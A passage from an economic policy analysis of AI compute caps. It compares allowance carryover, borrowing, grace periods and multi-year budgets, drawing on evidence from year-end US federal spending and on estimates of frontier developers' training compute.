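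The data cover 14.6 million federal contracts worth $2.6 trillion, signed between 2004 and 2009. If agencies had spent evenly, 1.9% of the money would have gone out each week. In the last week of the year it was 8.7%, or 4.9 times the average for other weeks. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney that colleagues in the East phoned him every 30 September at 9pm his time, when their own year had just ended, to ask whether he could use three more hours of spending. The pattern on the last day is consistent with his account, as spending on contracts under $100,000 was 75% higher in the Pacific time zone.

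Liebman and Mahoney checked whether the year-end rush was harmful or agencies were just buying things they needed anyway, using official ratings for 686 large information technology (IT) projects worth $130 billion. Of the spending on projects begun in the last week of the fiscal year, nearly half went to projects rated in the bottom two of five categories, compared with 8.6% for the rest of the year. With controls for agency, year and type of project, last-week spending still had more than twice the odds of a lower rating. The gap persisted among projects from the same contracting office, so weak offices that leave everything until September don't seem to explain it.

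Most of the difference comes from ratings by the agencies' own chief information officers, rather than from measured costs or delays. A few very large projects also heavily affect the results. When Liebman and Mahoney count every project equally, 10.6% of last-week projects have below-average ratings of this kind, compared with 5.7% of others, a smaller but still real gap.

### What changed when an agency could keep the money

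The Department of Justice has had special permission since 1992 to move some unspent money into a fund for IT and related projects, where it lasts up to five years. Its other spending still expires. This allows a useful comparison:

| Share of spending in the last week | IT | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | 3.4% | 9.3% |
| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% |

At other agencies, IT spending is more concentrated in the last week of the fiscal year than other spending is. At the Justice Department it is much less concentrated, and Liebman and Mahoney estimate that rollover reduced the last-week share by 9.5 percentage points. They also find no fall in quality there, but this is very weak evidence because it rests on one project begun in the last week.

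AI developers could not rush to use expiring allowances in quite the same way, because they would need free chips, whereas an agency can sign a large contract in an afternoon. A developer that normally keeps 80% of its chips busy can increase its compute use by at most a quarter in the last week, unless it rents more chips. Running chips also costs money, even when the allowances are about to expire. And a developer can try to sell its surplus allowances, while an agency cannot sell its unspent budget.

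A milder rush is still likely. A developer that owns spare chips would pay for little more than electricity to use its last allowances, so it might run low-value experiments for weeks in November and December. Under a cap meant to limit total compute, those experiments would add to the risk for very little benefit.

### Short grace periods

Liebman and Mahoney fitted a monthly version of their model to the September rush and the fall in project quality, then used it to compare budget rules. In the model, if agencies could keep unspent money indefinitely, Congress could cut their budgets by 13% without reducing the value of the spending. More limited rules achieved much of that gain.

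| Rule | Share of the gain from full rollover |
|---|---|
| One-month grace period | 41% |
| Two-month grace period | 66% |
| Four-month grace period | 90% |
| Two-year budget | 70% |
| Three-year budget | 90% |

With a grace period, once the new year's money arrives, the agency can spend the old money on ordinary needs and keep the new money for emergencies, so the rush doesn't simply move to the new deadline.

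A four-month grace period would let a developer use December's leftover allowances until the end of April. That is long enough to cover a two-month delay for safety tests but too short to build up a stockpile. The percentages don't apply to compute, because they come from a model in which agencies can spend a little more or less each month. If a training run needs 60 allowances and is delayed by six months, a four-month grace period saves only the allowances that the developer can use on other work by the end of April.

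Carryover works only if the government lets users keep what they save. In Liebman and Mahoney's model, agencies save nothing if they know that Congress will deduct their savings from their next budget. Basing new compute allowances on past use would have the same effect. But even if agencies think there is only a one-in-four chance that Congress will let them keep the money, rollover still produces more than half the gain it would if they were certain, because a small chance of using the money well later is better than spending it now on something of almost no value.

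Liebman and Mahoney also reject letting agencies keep half of what they save, since an agency would still prefer some poor spending today to losing half the money. The same objection applies to the exchange ratios that a compute regulator might use to prevent a sudden jump in compute use. Suppose an allowance will be worth 100 next year, but two saved allowances count as one. Saving it is then worth only 50, so the developer will use it this year on any work worth more than 50 after chip costs.

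## Fitting a multi-year budget to frontier training spending

Carryover and borrowing are worth most to a developer whose compute use jumps from year to year. The largest training runs are irregular, but company filings and outside estimates suggest that they take up a small part of a developer's compute and that total use mostly just grows.

### How big the largest runs are

Developers seldom say how long they train a model. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that pretraining can take months on tens of thousands of chips. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

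A run's length can be estimated from its size. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that Nvidia's H800 chip, which has the same peak speed as an H100, can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and that pretraining typically achieves 15% to 35% of this. At 35%, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size that Bornstein and Bedi estimate for a leading model, needs 33 million chip-days, or nearly four months on 300,000 chips.

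OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That capacity provides 636 million chip-days a year. A 10²⁷-FLOP training run would use about 5% of that total, or 12% if it achieved only 15% of peak speed.

Spending figures also suggest that final training runs, the ones that produced released models, took a small share of research compute. Denain and Wu estimated this share for three companies.

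| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their research spending when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the number of operations used to train each released model and converted it into dollars using assumed chip speeds and rental prices. The results are uncertain. One model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training total, and without the Hailuo family MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%.

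These shares probably understate how irregular training is. Epoch AI's OpenAI estimate leaves out the "derisking runs" that prepare for a final run, which would also use up allowances. Denain and Wu also point out that experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs do, so final runs' share of operations is larger than their share of spending. If final runs achieved 35% of peak speed and experiments 15%, final runs that took a tenth of the spending would perform about a fifth of the operations. Training would therefore look about twice as irregular under a scheme that counted FLOP as under one that counted chip-hours.

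Past growth is a poor guide to the size of the next training run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5 did not follow this pattern. Epoch AI thinks rapid growth could resume because developers now have more compute relative to the size of their runs. A developer could not realistically save enough allowances to cover a hundredfold increase.

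### Whether total compute is irregular too

A developer that has paid for chips wants to keep them in use. Anthropic's share prospectus, published in October 2026, shows that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, and that at most 27% of it went to serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The company links its current revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance, and says its compute base "did not fluctuate with in-period demand".

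That statement is about how many chips Anthropic had available, not how busy they were. Anthropic records the cost as chips become available, so its spending would look just as smooth if half of them stood idle. Its claim that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had is better evidence that the chips were in use. In the prospectus, which Gan quotes, Anthropic also calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, customers or internal use. If a training run starts late, Anthropic can use the chips for other work.

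Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic may not control the chips that cloud companies use to run their models, so they may be unable to switch those chips to research. But a developer can sometimes hand spare chips to a competitor. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), xAI arranged to hand its Colossus 1 data centre over to Anthropic when it could not make use of it.

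How much a developer's compute use appears to vary from year to year therefore depends on what the cap covers. Suppose a developer's chips do 1,000 units of work a year. Experiments take 540 units every year, a final training run takes another 120 every second year, and the rest goes to serving customers. Final runs then average 10% of the developer's research compute, roughly the share Denain and Wu found for OpenAI.

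| What the cap covers | Use in a year without a final run | Use in a year with one |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Research and training | 540 | 660 |
| Final runs only | 0 | 120 |

This developer has nothing to save if the cap covers all compute. If the cap covers just research and training, it needs to carry over only 60 units, a tenth of an average year's research. Multi-year flexibility is essential only if the scheme covers large runs alone, as Christoph's would.

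Total compute can still jump when a new data centre opens. Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips are available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is twice Anthropic's average monthly spending on all compute in the first half of the year. Under a cap on all compute, a late data centre is therefore more likely than a late training run to leave a developer with unused allowances.

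The split of a developer's compute between research and serving customers can also change quickly. Gan reports that research took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and half in 2025. If those shares applied to the chips OpenAI had at the end of each year, its research compute tripled and its compute for serving customers grew ninefold. A cap on research compute would have had to allow for the tripling, while a cap on all compute would have had to allow for both increases.

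### A delay that crossed the year-end

Anthropic postponed pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027, the kind of delay that carryover is meant to accommodate. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment with human values. Amodei said that no security incident prompted the delay.

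Suppose the run needs 60 allowances, spread evenly over 120 days, and the developer moves its start from 20 November to 1 January. Work requiring 21 allowances then moves into the new year. If unused allowances expire and the cap covers only research, the developer loses those 21 and needs 60 in the new year instead of 39. Carryover would let it use the 21 in the new year.

Under a cap on all compute, carryover may not help. If the chips that would have trained the model in December serve customers instead, they will use up the 21 allowances, and the developer will start January with nothing saved and still be 21 short.

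Even under a research cap, some of the saved allowances might be used up. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, which UA.News reports will make up for part of the lost time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security, mainly from the pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and inference teams, and that more than 100 others were following. Under a limit that covers only capability research, their new work would not use up the allowances saved for the run.

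Anthropic also says it will extend the delay if its safety work isn't far enough along in January, so a one-month grace period might run out before the model is ready.

A delay in the middle of the year is easier to make up for. If a developer stopped training for the first two weeks of August, it could avoid losing allowances under annual expiry by training about 10% faster than planned for the rest of the year. If its chips were already all in use, it would have to take some from other work.

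By the time a developer postpones a model's release, however, it has already spent the allowances for pretraining that model. It may have left over the compute it had set aside to serve the model to customers, but customers of its older models might use that anyway. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists one such postponement, OpenAI's decision in September to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

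New laws could make delays more common. UA.News reports that Amodei considered two ways for a law to slow development. It could limit the compute that companies use to make models more capable, or it could ban them from training or deploying a model above a certain capability until its safeguards were good enough. He prefers the second. If a government adopted both, a developer could hold enough allowances for a run but have to wait for permission to start it. Without carryover, the allowances could expire because the regulator was slow.

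### Why carryover can't steady chip rents

Compute prices also change. As described earlier, Amazon raised the price of one type of H100 rental by about 15% in two months in autumn 2026. Long contracts protect large developers from much of this, but not all. When Anthropic needs more compute than it has under contract, it buys short-term capacity, which usually costs more per unit.

A developer that uses saved allowances during a chip shortage adds to the competition for chips, which pushes up chip rents. Oil stocks can steady the price of oil because their owners can sell from them when supplies run short, but chip time cannot be stored.

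Carryover can even make chip rents less steady. In the earlier two-year example, developers evened out the allowance price by saving 30 units, which changed chip use from 100 units in each year to 70 and then 130. If the industry's chips could do only 120 units a year, developers would save 20, and the allowance price would be 120 in both years. But the last unit of compute in the busy year would be worth 140 after normal chip costs, so chip owners could raise rents by the difference of 20. Under expiry, developers would use only 100 units that year, so some chips would be idle and there would be no reason for rents to rise.

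Futures would give developers some protection. Suppose a developer plans to rent 50,000 chips for 90 days next spring, or 108 million chip-hours. Each $1 rise in the hourly rent adds $108 million to its costs. If it buys futures for all those hours on a rental index at $4 and the index reaches $5, the futures pay it $108 million. But if its own rent rises by $1.50, the futures leave $54 million of the increase uncovered, and traders call the risk of such a mismatch basis risk.

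According to the news site Transformer, several companies plan to offer such contracts: the exchange operator CME Group with the data company Silicon Data, Intercontinental Exchange with the start-up Ornn, and Architect Financial Technologies using an index from its partner Compute Desk.

The futures contracts may fit frontier developers poorly. Compute Desk's index uses prices from independent cloud companies and leaves out the private deals that the largest AI companies negotiate. Silicon Data also found that the performance of rented chips of the same type can vary by as much as 38%. Buyers of futures have to deposit more money when prices fall, so hedging could drain a developer's cash during a slump in AI, just when its investors were pulling back.

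### One developer over three years

Suppose a developer that doesn't trade allowances receives 100 a year and needs 60 units of compute a year for ordinary work. Once in three years, it also wants to do a 120-unit training run, which brings that year's use to 180. It needs 300 units over the three years, which its allowances exactly cover. This pattern of use is much too irregular for a cap on all compute, but it could fit a scheme that covers only large runs.

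| Planned use | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 180 | Expiry | 80 short in year three |
| 60, 60, 180 | Unlimited carryover | Covered exactly |
| 60, 60, 180 | Carryover, with no more than 50 saved | 30 short in year three |
| 180, 60, 60 | Unlimited carryover, no borrowing | 80 short in year one |
| 180, 60, 60 | Borrowing without interest | Covered exactly |
| 180, 60, 60 | Borrowing at 10% a year | 12.8 short in year three |
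| 60, 180, 60 | Carryover, and borrowing at 10% a year | 4 short in year three |

In the sixth row, the developer borrows 80 units in year one and owes 88 a year later. It repays the 40 it has to spare in year two, and the remaining debt of 48 grows to 52.8. In year three it again has only 40 to spare, so it ends up 12.8 short.

If unused allowances expire, the developer has only 40 units for its 120-unit run in year three, enough to train a model with a third of the planned compute. Splitting the run evenly across the year-end would leave it 20 units short in each of the two years, a total shortfall of 40 instead of 80. If it can carry over 50 saved units, it has 90 for the run in year three.

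Now suppose three such developers all peak in year three. Carryover lets them use a total of 540 units in a year with a cap of 300. If a different one peaked each year, their combined use would be 180 + 60 + 60 = 300 every year, and the developer doing the run could buy 40 units from each of the others instead of saving or borrowing. These developers therefore need carryover only when their runs coincide, which is also when it lets their total use exceed the yearly cap.

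Different developers' frontier training runs may well coincide. Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a new generation of chips reaches all of them at around the same time.

Large developers would find it harder to rely on trade. Epoch AI estimates the following compute for five of them at the end of 2025. The last two columns show what would happen if a regulator issued 1,000 allowances in proportion to that compute.

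| Developer | H100 equivalents | Allowances | Extra allowances for a year at 180% of its issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 284 | 228 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 258 | 207 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 194 | 155 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 163 | 130 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 100 | 80 |

OpenAI would have to buy almost a third of what the other four received, while SpaceXAI would need only 9%. The estimates are uncertain, especially for Google and Meta, which also use their chips for other businesses.

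### When the yearly issue grows

The example so far assumes that the regulator issues the same amount every year. OpenAI's computing power has recently grown about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Suppose the regulator instead increases the amount it issues to the developer at that rate, from 100 in the first year to 400 in the second and 1,600 in the third.

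Forty units saved in year one are then 2.5% of year three's issue. Suppose the developer's needs grow in proportion, so that it still uses 60% of its issue in the first two years and wants 180% in the third. It saves 40 units in year one and 160 in year two. In year three it wants 2,880 units and receives 1,600, and its 200 saved units cover less than a sixth of the gap.

Borrowing adds far more to an early year's allowance. A tenth of year three's allowance is 160 units, which would increase the developer's year-one allowance from 100 to 260. The debt is also easier to clear. If the developer's busy year comes first, it borrows 80 units and owes 88 a year later at 10% interest. In year two it uses 60% of its 400 units, which leaves 160, enough to clear the whole debt at once.

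| Yearly growth in the issue | Share of a year-three shortage covered by savings | Increase in year one from borrowing a tenth of year three's issue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% |
| Twofold | 38% | 40% |
| Threefold | 22% | 90% |
| Fourfold | 16% | 160% |

A developer can use borrowed or saved allowances only if it has enough chips. When computing capacity is growing quickly, this limits borrowing more than saving, because a developer uses saved allowances later, when it has more chips.

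The growth rate in the table is the rate at which a government chooses to raise allowances. A cap meant to slow AI development would probably grow more slowly than developers want, and the more slowly it grew, the more carryover would matter. Growth in computing capacity may also slow. Epoch AI has estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time needed to build it.

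Borrowing against growth is risky for the regulator. Suppose a developer borrows 160 units because it expects to receive 1,600 in year three, and the government then decides that allowances should only double each year. The developer receives 400 units in year three instead, and repaying the debt takes 40% of them before interest. The developer would have a strong reason to oppose the slower growth, and the regulator might hesitate to choose it.

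With fourfold annual growth, the scheme would reach a yearly rate of 260 units about eight months later without borrowing. Borrowing 160 units therefore puts the developer about eight months ahead, and safety researchers might have needed that time.

### Three ways to write the rule

A law could give developers flexibility across several years in at least three ways. Under a fixed three-year budget, a developer allotted 100 units a year could use its 300 units at any time before the end of year three, when a new budget begins. A rolling limit would cap its use in any three consecutive years at the total the regulator issued for those years. The regulator could also issue 100 units each year and let the developer save up to 50 of them.

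| | Fixed three-year budget | Rolling three-year limit | Annual issue with up to 50 saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage if planned use is 60, 60, 180 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Most it can use in one year | 300 | 300 | 150 |
| Most it can use in two consecutive years | 600 | 300 | 250 |
| Most it can use in year three if the regulator cuts that year's issue to 60 | 180 | 140 | 110 |

The last row assumes that the developer used 60 units in each of the first two years and that the government promised not to change the fixed budget.

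The fixed budget and the rolling limit suit the developer's plan equally well, but the fixed budget has the same loophole as a calendar-year average, because the developer could use 300 units in year three and another 300 in year four. A ceiling on run size would at least keep the developer from putting all 600 units into one model.

The fixed budget also has the most dangerous deadline. If the 120-unit run slips from December of year three to January, the developer loses 120 allowances. It can use its new budget for the run, but will then have only enough left for ordinary work in years five and six. To avoid losing the allowances, it might start the run before its safety tests are complete or, if it has spare chips, rush to use the allowances on low-value work, as agencies do with expiring money.

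The rolling limit handles the delay better. The developer uses 60 units in each of years two and three and 180 in year four, for a total of exactly 300. The developer can still lose unused allowance, because a year of low use eventually drops out of the calculation. If the regulator recalculates the limit every month, the developer loses the unused allowance gradually instead of all on one date.

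If allowances are issued annually, the developer loses some whenever its savings exceed 50 units. In the planned case, it has 80 units left at the end of year two and must sell or lose 30. The delayed run would still be 30 units short in year four. A developer that expects this shortfall can start looking for a seller two years earlier.

Each rule affects new companies differently. Only five companies have had the money to develop frontier models, according to Second Thoughts, but a lack of chips would not necessarily keep others out. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a well-funded newcomer might be able to rent chips that other companies use now. The newcomer would also need allowances. If the regulator has already distributed three years of them, a company that arrives in year two has to buy from its competitors or wait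 until year four. The regulator could hold some back for newcomers, but it would have to guess how many.

Under a rolling limit, a company with no earlier use could use all 300 units in its first year, while an established company that had used 100 in each of the last two years could use only 100. That helps newcomers, but it gives existing developers a reason to set up new subsidiaries, unless the regulator counts a subsidiary's use together with its parent's. Annual auctions are simpler, since a newcomer can bid every year, although established developers may have a stockpile of allowances.

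An annual issue also gives the regulator the most power to tighten the cap. If it cuts year three's issue from 100 to 60, the developer has only those 60 units and the 50 it has saved. Under the rolling limit, it would have 140 units for that year. A cut under the rolling limit is hardest on a developer that has just done a large run. One that used 60 units in year one and 180 in year two would have only 20 left in year three, a third of what it needs for ordinary work. A government that had promised a fixed budget couldn't make the cut until the next period.

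Whatever the rule, a sudden cut in allowances would be expensive for developers with long chip contracts. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a September 2026 Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, and that about 80% of this was impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use. If a government cut a cap on all compute, Anthropic might have to pay for chips it could not legally run, whereas under a research cap it could use them to serve customers.

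Earlier notice would reduce this cost. Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it could order fewer chips if a regulator announced cuts two years in advance. But developers could also use that time to save or borrow allowances. With a savings limit of 50 and no borrowing, each could postpone using at most half of one year's allowances. Under a new three-year budget, a developer with enough chips could use its whole budget before the cut took effect.
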